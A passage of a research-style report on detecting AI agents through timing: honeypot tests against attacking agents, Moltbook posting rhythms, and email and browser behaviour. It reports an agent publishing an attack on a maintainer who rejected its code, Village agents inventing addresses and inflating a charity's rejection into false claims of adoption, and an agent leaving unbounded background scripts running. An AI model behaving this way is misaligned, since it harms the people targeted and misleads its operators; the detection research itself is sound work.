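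Reworr and Volkov describe two of the candidates. One followed an injected instruction and had a median interval of 1.72 seconds over 37 intervals. They counted it as passing the timing test, although it was right at the threshold. The other also followed injected instructions, but its intervals often exceeded 10 seconds, with a mean of 5.9 seconds and a median of 4.3 over 266 intervals. They concluded that this was probably a person who had gone along with the instructions, but allowed that it could have been a slow agent.

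That conclusion is much weaker by 2026 standards. A median of 4.3 seconds is the same as GPT 5.4 Nano's in *Honeyval* and close to the median reply time on Moltbook. The comparison is rough because writing a web server's response is a different task from typing a command. But an agent that reasons before each command could easily exceed a 1.7-second threshold and be classified as human.

By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen attempts, from seven addresses, had passed the language test, and only three of those had also passed the timing test. The timing test was meant to remove people, but the 11 attempts it removed could have come from people, slow agents or both.

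The test also depends on attackers entering commands one at a time, which *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) identifies as a general assumption behind SSH honeypots. An attacker who sends a single command along with the login leaves no interval to measure.

### What newer honeypots time

Embedded instructions have become less useful as models have learned to resist them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection is generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 and alerts the agent that the server is hostile. In the paper's design, an agent must instead provide revealing information to get something it is seeking. For example, the server may demand a written change record before it releases a set of passwords, and the researchers then identify the model from its writing style.

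This system uses timing to identify the harness. The server accepts a request that should take only a moment, then never responds. Each harness has its own default time limit for commands, so when the connection drops narrows down which harness the attacker is using. The server can also measure how long the harness waits before retrying and check whether requests overlap, which shows that the harness runs several tool calls at once. Pasquini and colleagues combined these clues with others that do not involve timing, such as how a harness hides passwords from the model, and identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

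A single interval can be misleading. In one logged run, the model Grok 4.6, working in the Hermes harness, waited about two and a half minutes between its first request and the next ones. Less than a minute later, it gave its real name and four false ones within 0.4 seconds. An observer could have taken the sender for a person from the long gap alone, or for a script from the burst alone.

The experiments involved known software in a controlled setting, and little comparable evidence exists about agents in real attacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that knowledge of how attacking agents behave was "almost entirely lacking", and urged organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting it. An email recipient cannot use the hanging-request method, because mail servers relay the message and the recipient has no open connection to the agent.

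## Activity rhythms over days

Unlike a single reply, several days of activity can show whether an account acts at regular intervals and whether it ever stops long enough for a person to sleep.

Researchers looked for regular timing on Twitter long before language models could run accounts. Zhang and Paxson's *Detecting and Analyzing Automated Activity on Twitter* (2011) used only the times of tweets. People's tweets fall roughly evenly across the minutes of the hour, whereas scheduled jobs tend to post at the same few minutes, and some programs spread their tweets more evenly than chance would. By this test, 16% of active accounts were highly automated. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (2012), by Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, combined the entropy of an account's timing with features of its text and profile to sort accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", which are run partly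 by a person and partly by a program.

Both studies asked whether a program was posting. For agents driven by language models, most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, where every account is supposed to belong to an AI agent, so the question there is whether a person told the agent to post.

### Li's test of autonomy

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and within days drew worldwide attention for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion or threatened humanity. Li wanted to know whether the agents had come up with these posts on their own. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits, and Li expected a person's prompts to disturb that rhythm.

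The study measured the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each account's posts. It left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others. Of the 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had enough posts to measure, and their median CoV was 1.08.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
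| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li thus labelled 15.3% of these accounts autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. The human-influenced group has 5,387 accounts, just under a tenth of all authors in the data.

Li then traced each of six viral themes to the first account that posted on it. Three of these accounts had a CoV above 1.0, and none of the six was clearly autonomous. A fourth theme, hostility to humans, began with an account whose CoV was 0.88. Li attributed it to people anyway, because the theme's share of posts fell from 0.43% before a shutdown of the site to 0.06% afterwards.

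This is weak evidence about where the themes came from. An account's CoV over two weeks cannot show who prompted a particular post, and a theme can become less common just because interest fades. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a smaller sample of Moltbook posts, the share containing religious language fell from 14.3% on January 29 to 3.5% on February 8, while talk of hackathons and cryptocurrency grew.

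Li had no accounts of known type to test the labels on, so he or she compared them with other signs of human involvement. Timing had no significant association with content markers such as promotional language, or with features of the owner's Twitter account such as its number of followers. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both comparisons. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human influence. But the same result would be expected if irregular timing had little to do with human influence.

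Li found that spam came disproportionately from irregular accounts. In one group of 118 identical posts, every post came from an account with a CoV above 2.0. Li counts such posts as human-influenced, and a person presumably set them up. But posting the same sentence 118 times is typical of a script, so a high CoV does not mean someone was prompting each post.

### Irregular posts from an unattended agent

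An unattended agent that posts at each heartbeat with probability *p* has a CoV of √(1 − *p*), as shown earlier. This can be too high for Li's autonomous label but never exceeds 1. Selective posting could therefore explain many of the unclear cases, but not a CoV well above 1.0. Other ordinary behaviour can produce a CoV that high, as these calculated examples show.

| What the unattended agent does | CoV | Li's label |
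|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at a random half of its wake-ups | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Has 20 gaps of four hours, then 20 of half an hour | 0.78 | Unclear |
| Posts three times, a minute apart, every four hours | 1.40 | Human-influenced |
| Has 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours | 1.44 | Human-influenced |

A schedule change like the one in the third row can reach thousands of agents at once because they follow instructions that the platform publishes. *Form Without Function* quotes a version of Moltbook's instructions that told agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. It identified six changes to the instruction files in 40 days. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the heartbeat file in March. A sudden shift across many accounts is a sign of shared software, but it also raises each account's CoV.

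Bursts are also common. Among the 100 most active long-running agents on Moltbook, 142,573 of the 545,833 gaps between actions (26%) were shorter than a second. *Form Without Function* pooled the gaps and found many more very short and very long ones than random timing would produce, which it attributes to software working in batches. Pooling agents that post at different rates accounts for some of this, since it has the same effect even if each agent posts at random, but it does not account for the gaps of less than a second.

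Few studies have timing data from agents whose operation is fully known. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) does, because the researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. They scheduled a session every 20 minutes, which would give 504 sessions in a week, but each agent completed only about 400. The researchers intervened in the timing only to keep the agents running. When a session hit a server limit or a rate limit, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. If the missing sessions had fallen at random, the CoV of the intervals between sessions would have been about 0.45, close to the top of Li's autonomous range. The CoV for posts would be higher, unless the agent posted in every session.

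*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes three Moltbook agents whose "machine signatures", in Lewis's judgement, rule out a person controlling them like puppets. Regular timing alone cannot rule that out, because it shows that a timer is running but not who chose the words. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that the operator's configuration files shape what a Moltbook agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. An operator who writes "promote this coin in every post" into such a file controls the content without changing the agent's regular heartbeat.

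### The shutdown as an experiment

Li's main evidence for the labels comes from the aftermath of a security failure. Wiz, a security company, found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, including the keys that let agents post. The site went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Li reasoned that agents under close human control would return on a different schedule from those running alone. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

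Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention. The owner might reconnect the agent within the hour and then leave it alone for a week. The number of agents per owner may also matter, because someone with hundreds of agents would need longer to reconnect them than someone with one. According to Wiz, about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

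Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In most of the paper, Li says that human-influenced agents did. But to explain a high share of regular accounts between February 3 and 6, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did.

The comparison figure of 36.9% is also uncertain. Li's main results put the share of accounts with a CoV above 1.0 at 54.8%, and Li does not explain the difference. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days and showed less human influence. With 54.8% as the comparison, the excess among early returners shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33, which would still be large if Li calculated both percentages in the same way.

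A more basic problem is that the shutdown may have affected the labels it was meant to test. Li reports removing only gaps of under a second, which suggests that the long gap left by the shutdown stayed in the data. If so, an agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would have a CoV of about 1.0 or more, even if it had been active for the whole fortnight, and Li would have labelled it human-influenced. Accounts created after the restart could not have this gap in their records. Accounts that posted just after the restart were probably more likely than the average account to have existed before it, so more of them would have the gap. Some of the 87.7% may therefore reflect the age of the accounts.

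Li's analysis of shorter periods gives this explanation some support. Only 9.2% of accounts were regular between January 30 and February 2, compared with 47.9% between February 3 and 6 and 39.3% between February 7 and 10. The two later periods exclude the shutdown, and both figures are far above the 15.3% for the full fortnight. But short records lower the CoV even without a gap, and many of the later accounts were new, so these figures do not show how many accounts the gap affected. The gap cannot explain every irregular account, because most accounts were still not regular in the later periods.

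Li's dates also need correcting. Li puts the closure at about 17:35 UTC on January 31 and the restart at about 13:25 on February 3, about 68 hours later. A restart at the same time on February 2 would give almost exactly 44 hours. Price and colleagues counted 41,518 comments on February 2 and have no entry for February 1, and Li's own counts include comments from February 2. If the site did reopen on February 2 and Li measured from the time stated in the paper, the "first six hours" began a full day after the restart and could not show who came back first.

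This evidence does not show that Moltbook's agents were autonomous. People could easily post through them, and some certainly did, but the shutdown does not show that the CoV can identify which agents they used. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with extensive use of AI tools, and warns that it may still contain errors.

The two weeks Li studied were also unusual for the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook until October 6. Weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. Many early accounts were short experiments. Of the 629 accounts Li labelled autonomous in the first part of the data, 474 never posted again.

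### Accounts that act together

Comparing accounts can reveal automation that no single account's CoV would show. Four Moltbook accounts together wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the comments Li collected up to February 5. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They posted nearly all of their datable comments on February 5. The busiest account wrote 46,074 comments, or about one every two seconds if it kept going for the whole day.

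Li infers that one operator ran all four accounts from a script. The volume and the single day of activity make automation almost certain. The 12-second gap is weaker evidence of a shared owner, because unrelated programs that watch for new posts will also respond within seconds of each other. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li acknowledges that this does not fit with a single operator.

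Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for coordination among 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days. They found 160 pairs of agents whose periods of activity overlapped by more than half, including one pair with an overlap of 95%. They also checked for shared naming patterns and duplicate text, and across all three measures found signs of coordination in 13.7% of the agents. The additional measures help because timing alone can mislead. If two strangers install the same software with the same default schedule, their agents will be active at similar times.

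### Does the account sleep?

One person cannot run an account by hand for days without a break, so an account that never pauses must have either automation or several people behind it. A nightly pause is much weaker evidence that a person is running the account, because OpenClaw lets an operator restrict an agent's checks to set hours, and an agent that runs on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid.

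A nightly pause can be detected within days, even in an account that posts infrequently. If an account posts five times a day at random hours, a particular eight-hour stretch has a 13% chance of containing no posts on any one day, so one quiet night is weak evidence of a regular pause. The chance that the same eight hours stay empty five days in a row is about 1 in 25,000.

Most accounts on Moltbook were not active long enough for such a test. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes, and only 13% of accounts were active for 72 hours or more. For the busiest accounts, posting volume can be used instead of a long record. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found accounts with up to about 5,000 posts in twelve days. The highest count works out to one post every three and a half minutes around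 the clock, or one every two and a third minutes for someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents, taken together, had a daily rhythm, with activity peaking during North American and European business hours. Agents do not need sleep, so the researchers took this as indirect evidence that people were running most of them interactively. Brach and colleagues repeat the conclusion more firmly, saying the pattern indicates that human operators often trigger the posts.

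Sign-up times are another possible explanation for the rhythm. A new agent could join only after a person had verified it by email and with a post on X, which people mostly do while awake. In the data from Price and colleagues, 6,886 of the 20,040 posts (about a third) were their author's only post. If agents tend to post soon after joining, the daily rhythm will largely follow sign-up times, even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

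The shutdown may also have shaped the rhythm. Price and colleagues found that the busiest hours for posts began at 15:00 and 16:00 UTC, mid-morning in New York and late afternoon in much of Europe. But 39% of the posts in their data date from February 2. If the site reopened at about 13:25 UTC that day, all of those posts must have been made in the afternoon or evening UTC. Zhang, Mei and colleagues used data that cover the same days.

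Records of individual agents avoid some of these problems. Price and colleagues plotted the hours of activity for the 20 most active agents that had lasted at least a day. They used entropy to measure how evenly each agent spread its actions over the day. An agent equally active in all 24 hours would score 4.58 bits, and one active in a single hour would score 0. One agent scored 4.56, which is almost perfectly even. Another scored 0.89, which is slightly more concentrated than an even split between two hours.

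All 20 profiles differed significantly from an even spread. This result is easy to get, because the test treats every action as independent and one burst of a hundred comments is enough to produce it. The researchers suggest that the narrowest profiles come from fixed execution windows, and that the broad ones may come from interactive use or from operation in several places. Zhang, Mei and colleagues inferred almost the reverse, taking concentration in certain hours as a sign that people were involved, but neither group knew how the agents had run.

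A large population of agents can also resemble people in its overall timing. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a Moltbook post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, much as earlier research had found for Twitter. So a human-like curve for a whole site does not show that its users are people.

### MJ Rathbun's 59 hours

In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code, and the account then published a 1,100-word post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote about the case on his blog, The Shamblog, and asked readers to help him analyse the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. One reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data.

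The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers the activity pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The full 59 hours include three nights, so it is very unlikely that one person did the work by hand. They are weaker evidence about the attack itself, because anyone can stay at a keyboard for eight hours. An operator could also have ordered the post in a private message, which would not appear on GitHub. Shambaugh wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

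He also plotted the account's activity by hour of the day but put little weight on the result. Much of the agent's activity was in response to other people, so he thought the plot reflected when American users were active more than anything about the agent. For example, an agent might take one action an hour on its own initiative and also answer 60 messages a day, 50 of them during its correspondents' twelve daytime hours. It would average 5.2 actions an hour in their daytime and 1.8 at night, so it would appear to slow down every night even though its own schedule never changed.

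One way around this problem is to count only actions that do not answer anyone, such as starting a new blog post or offering code to a new project. Another is to check whether activity stops at night or only decreases. In the example it never stops, and Shambaugh likewise found regular activity through the night. The same caution applies to Moltbook, where agents comment mostly on new posts. If people prompt a minority of agents during the day, replies from the others will follow the same hours.

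The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published in a later post on The Shamblog, the operator described telling an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects and responding to comments. These reminders fit the agent's regular activity day and night.

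The operator described supervising the agent with "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the word "not" seems to be missing, judging by the rest of the passage.

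No one has verified this account, and the operator had a reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. For the last possibility, he cited Li's study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li actually found that 54% of accounts with at least five posts were irregular.

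The 59 hours are strong evidence against a person doing everything by hand. They do little to distinguish between the other two possibilities, since an operator can type a ten-word order in a few seconds at any point in a three-day run. To distinguish between those, Shambaugh had to rely on other evidence, including the personality file that the operator shared. It contained the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans "bully or intimidate" the agent. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file, which the agent could edit.

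## Follow-ups, initiative and persistence

A person who emails a stranger and gets no answer may write once more and then give up. The number and spacing of these further messages, or follow-up cadence, could help distinguish agents from people, because the two stop for different reasons. People run out of time, feel awkward about asking again or lose interest. An agent stops when its model, its instructions or a technical limit ends the work.

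Persistence combines how often a sender starts conversations, what share of incoming messages it answers, and when it stops writing. These can vary independently. A customer service agent may start no conversations and answer every message, while a sales agent may start 200 conversations a day and send each person a single email. A recipient can see whether a sender answers and when it stops writing, but only the operator or the platform can count the conversations the sender starts with other people.

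### What makes an agent write again

A language model carries information from one run to the next only if the software stores it and puts it back into the prompt. For an agent to write again days later, something must start a new run, and something in the prompt must lead the model to send a message.

A standing goal can keep an agent working indefinitely. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, has had a group of AI agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the prompt includes a reminder of the current goal, the agent's own notes and its recent actions. The goal is as prominent in the hundredth prompt as in the first, and a goal such as reducing global poverty as much as possible is never finished.

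The notes work as a task list. If an agent notes that an email still needs sending, it will probably send it in its next session. But Village agents condense their memory as they go and can lose notes. Binksmith describes agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again, which to a follower would look just like a person losing interest.

A timer starts new runs whether or not anyone has replied, which can cause trouble if the agent also has a rule to answer every message. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had defined when an email was finished. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of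 tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. A person would rarely answer the same email three times, but a badly configured auto-reply script might, so repeated replies don't prove that the sender is an AI agent.

The Yahoo data also showed that people answer a smaller share of their email as more of it arrives. An agent can answer the hundredth email as readily as the first until it reaches a spending or rate limit. A reply rate that stays level as mail increases would therefore suggest automation, but a correspondent cannot measure that rate from outside.

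### Starting and answering in a simulated office

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), Miao, Chen and colleagues studied how agents start conversations and how they answer them. They simulated two groups of people whose real emails are public. One was 149 employees of the energy company Enron, who sent about 34,000 emails between 2000 and 2002. The other was 1,104 participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, who sent 165,000 messages from 2015 to 2025. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played each person. Whenever the software woke an agent, the agent read its waiting messages and chose to reply, start a conversation or do nothing.

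In the first experiments, the software woke each Enron agent every three hours. The agents soon stopped initiating conversations, and the email traffic died away. Giving the agents 32 days of real email history and a detailed professional profile improved some measures but did not prevent the collapse.

The researchers then had a tenth of the accounts send real emails from the archive. This kept the network active, but the other agents wrote too much. Miao and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them respond too readily, though they did not test this. They also suspect the schedule, which gave every agent eight chances a day to write.

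The collapse does not show that deployed agents lack initiative. Office workers write because a meeting is coming up or a customer has complained, but the simulated employees had no such events and no assigned goal. Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence on deployed agents, which also suggests that they show little initiative. Their agents had heartbeats and scheduled jobs but very rarely used them to pursue a goal unprompted. Even an agent told to act autonomously kept asking its operator for detailed instructions.

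### Four ways to schedule an agent

Miao and colleagues next compared four ways of deciding when to wake each agent. They measured daily rhythm as the correlation between the number of emails in each weekday hour and the number 24 hours later. They measured weekend activity as the average number of emails on a weekend day divided by the average on a weekday. The error for each measure is the difference between the simulated and real values, so 0 is a perfect match.

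| What decides when an agent wakes | Daily-rhythm error | Weekend error |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval, the same for everyone | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| The model, which chooses when to check its email next | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Random sampling from the hours of the day when the person used to write | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| A Hawkes process fitted to the person's past emails | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The fixed interval does not change for nights or weekends. Its daily error is probably large because it is too regular. The correlation in the whole Enron archive was 0.38, so an error of 0.58 implies a simulated value of about 0.96 or −0.20. If every agent wakes at the same hours each day, a value near 1 is much more likely.

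When the model chose its own times, it came fairly close on weekends but missed much of the daily rhythm. Miao and colleagues conclude that language models cannot reliably work out such rhythms from the text of past emails.

Hour-of-day sampling gets the nights roughly right but ignores the day of the week. Enron's employees sent only 7% of their email at weekends, so an average weekend day was about a fifth as busy as a weekday. A scheduler that treats every day alike would produce a weekend-to-weekday ratio of about 1 and an error of about 0.8, not far from the measured 0.98. Hour-of-day sampling also draws each time independently, so it misses the bursts in which one email leads to another.

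The Hawkes process, which combines a routine with bursts of activity, had a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week. It did best on both measures, but it is based on a person's past activity and would not account for a holiday or a change of shift. In the version tested, only an agent's own earlier emails raised its chance of waking, so an urgent message from someone else could not wake it.

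The language model contributed little to this realism. A Hawkes process without a language model had even smaller errors on Enron, at 0.08 for the daily rhythm and 0.02 for weekends. On the IETF archive, the errors were 0.19 and 0.11 without a language model and 0.32 and 0.27 with one.

The four-way comparison covers only Enron, with four runs of eight days each. Each run began on a Monday and included one weekend, so the weekend errors are based on four weekends. A newer model might also choose better times. The difference in cost is less likely to change. The fixed schedule cost about $13 in model fees and the Hawkes schedule about $1.40, because the Hawkes schedule woke agents less often. An operator might therefore give up regular timing just to save money.

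### Few replies on Moltbook

Agents can also reply too little. On Moltbook, fewer than one comment in ten got a direct reply. Eziz applied the same method to comments from the same period in six Reddit forums on programming, data or AI, and found that 36% got a direct reply. In Moltbook's building and technical forums, the closest match, the figure was 1.7%.

Two-way exchanges were even rarer. Of the 162,430 pairs in which one agent replied to another within a thread, the other replied back in only 1,621, or 1%. Posts with any comments averaged 5.6 direct comments, and each direct comment drew an average of only 0.15 replies.

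Few comments got a reply, and those that did usually got it quickly. Eziz found that 9.42% of comments had a reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour, so a comment with no reply after five minutes had only about a 0.4% chance of getting one in the next 55 minutes. People often take much longer than ten minutes to reply, so ten minutes of silence from a person means very little.

The difference between the simulated office and Moltbook may come from what the software shows the model. The simulation gave each agent its waiting messages and prompted it to decide what to do about them. On Moltbook, an agent that had left a comment might never reopen the thread. Eziz also mentions the site's post ranking and moderation, and agents working in batches, as possible causes. Email agents can be unresponsive too. Binksmith reports that Village agents often leave incoming email unread while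 they work on something else.

### The AI Village emails

An agent with a goal and an email account may start many conversations. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which one agent had built to help reduce poverty. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, sending rejections to two different agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its rejection as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens more emails, the agents inflated the claim until they were claiming that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Two rejections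 would discourage many people, but these agents responded by writing more, as MJ Rathbun did when answering a rejection with an attack.

The number of emails varied widely by model. The four Claude agents attempted an average of about 75 each, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and o3 sent none. With so few agents, some of this difference may come from the roles they happened to take on. The total also counts first emails and any follow-ups together, so it measures how readily the agents started writing but not how long they pursued one person.

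On December 25, 2025, the Village agents had a new goal of doing random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers. One of them, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious and said so publicly. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's public logs.

The agent emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14 a.m. Pacific time, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Pike at 10:43. The gaps of 14 and 15 minutes are nearly equal, but each recipient saw only one email. Pike's copy shows an arrival time of 5:43 a.m. That odd hour is better explained by the Village's schedule than by when the sender sleeps, since the agents run from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time on weekdays.

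The logs also show the agent using a task list to continue work from one session to the next. It wrote to Pike through Gmail's ordinary web page, which took several short sessions. One session ended after the agent had typed the address, another after the subject and another after the body. Each time, it recorded that the email had not been sent and what remained to be done, and the next session continued from there. The agent reported that the email had been sent six minutes after the first of these notes.

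After the complaint, the project's staff updated the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email, and also messaged them directly. Willison quotes Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, as saying that the agents were following the instruction so far and that the change should probably have come sooner. Willison first thought disabling the email accounts would be better, but then realised that agents with unrestricted computers could register for free webmail, so they needed the instruction anyway.

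Under the stricter system the Village had in place by June 2026, agents must submit the recipient and text of any new outreach to staff, who approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who write first need no approval. In this report's terms, an agent's first emails are now under mixed control, while its replies can still be autonomous. An outsider who compared the agents' outreach before and after these changes would see a sharp drop in initiative, but the operator's decision would be the cause.

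### Agents that keep going

For agents without such restrictions, the model often partly determines when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, determine whether to run the model again. OpenAI's framework ends a run when the model produces text of the desired type and requests no more tools. MetaGPT continues a run until the model signals that it is time to stop or the run reaches a maximum number of rounds.

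Such caps help only if developers use them correctly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches an agent's code for loops with no effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one of those projects, the software called the model again each time the model's output included a web search request. The model might stop after two searches, but that code set no limit.

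These 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the search could not detect agents that keep working without making progress when their code looks sound. On the other hand, Hou and colleagues found faults that could cause endless loops, but did not measure how often they do. If a loop includes sending an email, the recipient could get the same message many times.

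Shapira and colleagues tried to cause endless activity on purpose, in four ways:

- They asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and stopped.
- They asked Ash to keep updating a file and check that the file stayed current. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
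- They had Ash contact another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
- They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted about an hour, until the agents ended the scheduled jobs that kept it going.

The agents did stop talking, and sooner than two people discussing an interesting subject might have. The background scripts were more persistent than the conversations. After Ash handed the task to a script, no model was judging whether the work still made sense. A repeated message can therefore come from a script that an agent wrote and left running, in which case the script determines the timing.

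An earlier incident gave the researchers the idea for these tests. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to make them continue. The owner, despite having access to the agents, had thought they were continuing on their own.

### Sales follow-ups

Follow-up cadence should matter most in sales email, but the only public evidence of how AI agents behave there is vendors' documentation and recipients' anecdotes. No one has published measurements of how many times AI sales agents write to someone who does not answer, or at what intervals, so their behavior cannot be soundly compared with that of older automated sequences.

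The documentation suggests that an AI agent's follow-ups may look like those of a conventional automated sequence, in which a script sends prewritten emails on set days until the recipient replies or the emails run out. Microsoft lets companies that use its Sales Development agent set the number and timing of follow-ups in much the same way, though the model may choose the wording.

A script that sends emails on days 0, 3, 7 and 14 leaves gaps of 3, 4 and 7 days, with a coefficient of variation of 0.36. An agent with the same settings would produce the same gaps, and so would a salesperson who uses a scheduling tool or follows a company rule. Two recipients who compared dates could discover the shared schedule, but they could not tell from it whether a script, an agent or a salesperson had written to them. A test of language, like the one in Palisade Research's honeypot, would do more to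 rule out a script.

Agents may also differ from salespeople in whom they pursue. Microsoft describes another of its products, the Sales Qualification Agent, as emailing and following up with many potential customers at once, particularly the lower-priority ones that salespeople don't have time for. If it works as described, people whom a busy salesperson would have dropped will get a second email. However, Microsoft's description covers only the product's intended use and includes no figures on its actual behavior.

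The anecdotes are just as limited. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes two sales emails he received after commenting about his database software on a technology forum in August 2026. Both senders disclosed that they were AI agents. One, from the iLands platform, offered a $20 research report and promised "no follow-up spam". Jay published his account the day the emails arrived, too soon to know whether the agent would follow up.

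Even a kept promise might make little difference to the recipient. When dozens of agents on one platform each write once, as iLands agents did to Jeff Sebo, they fill the inbox as one persistent sender would. Jay proposes that an agent stop after one message unless the person replies. Agents that followed this rule would have no follow-up cadence to measure.

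## Typing, scrolling and mouse movement on web pages

When an agent sends a message through a contact form, the website can record hundreds of timed events before the message arrives, whereas a single email gives the recipient only one timestamp.

A page records these events with a script that runs in the visitor's browser. The browser notifies the script when a key or mouse button goes down and again when it comes up. The script can also log when the visitor pastes text, changes the contents of a field or switches to another tab.

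A site that records when each key and mouse button is pressed and released can calculate how long each keystroke and click lasted and how long the gap was between keystrokes. The pointer's recorded positions show its path across the page. One second of continuous mouse movement can produce about 60 positions, so even a short visit by a person leaves a detailed record.

### Seven agents and 56 students

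In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 undergraduates on a website they built for the study. Five of the agents were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source.

Students and agents did the same three tasks. They booked a flight through a long form, put three cheap keyboards in a shopping cart, and read a forum thread and posted a summary of it. The researchers collected 1,000 sessions from each agent and 546 from the students.

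They then trained a classifier to sort the sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people, and tested it on a fifth of the data. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when it misses members of a class or wrongly includes others. The classifier scored 0.82 using only details of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, 0.9994 using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, and 1 using everything combined.

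The most useful single behaviour was whether the visitor pasted text. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted, while Claude normally changed the contents of a field directly, without pressing any keys. Agents in the forum task had instructions to type their reply and not paste it, but only Claude changed its method. People also paste, for instance when they have drafted a long reply elsewhere, so pasting may be a weaker signal outside the experiment.

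The table shows average times for the students and the agents that typed with individual key presses. The speeds are calculated from the two averages, assuming five characters per word.

| Who typed | Key held down | Gap before next key | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97 ms | 120 ms | 55 words a minute |
| Manus | 53 ms | 1.4 ms | 220 words a minute |
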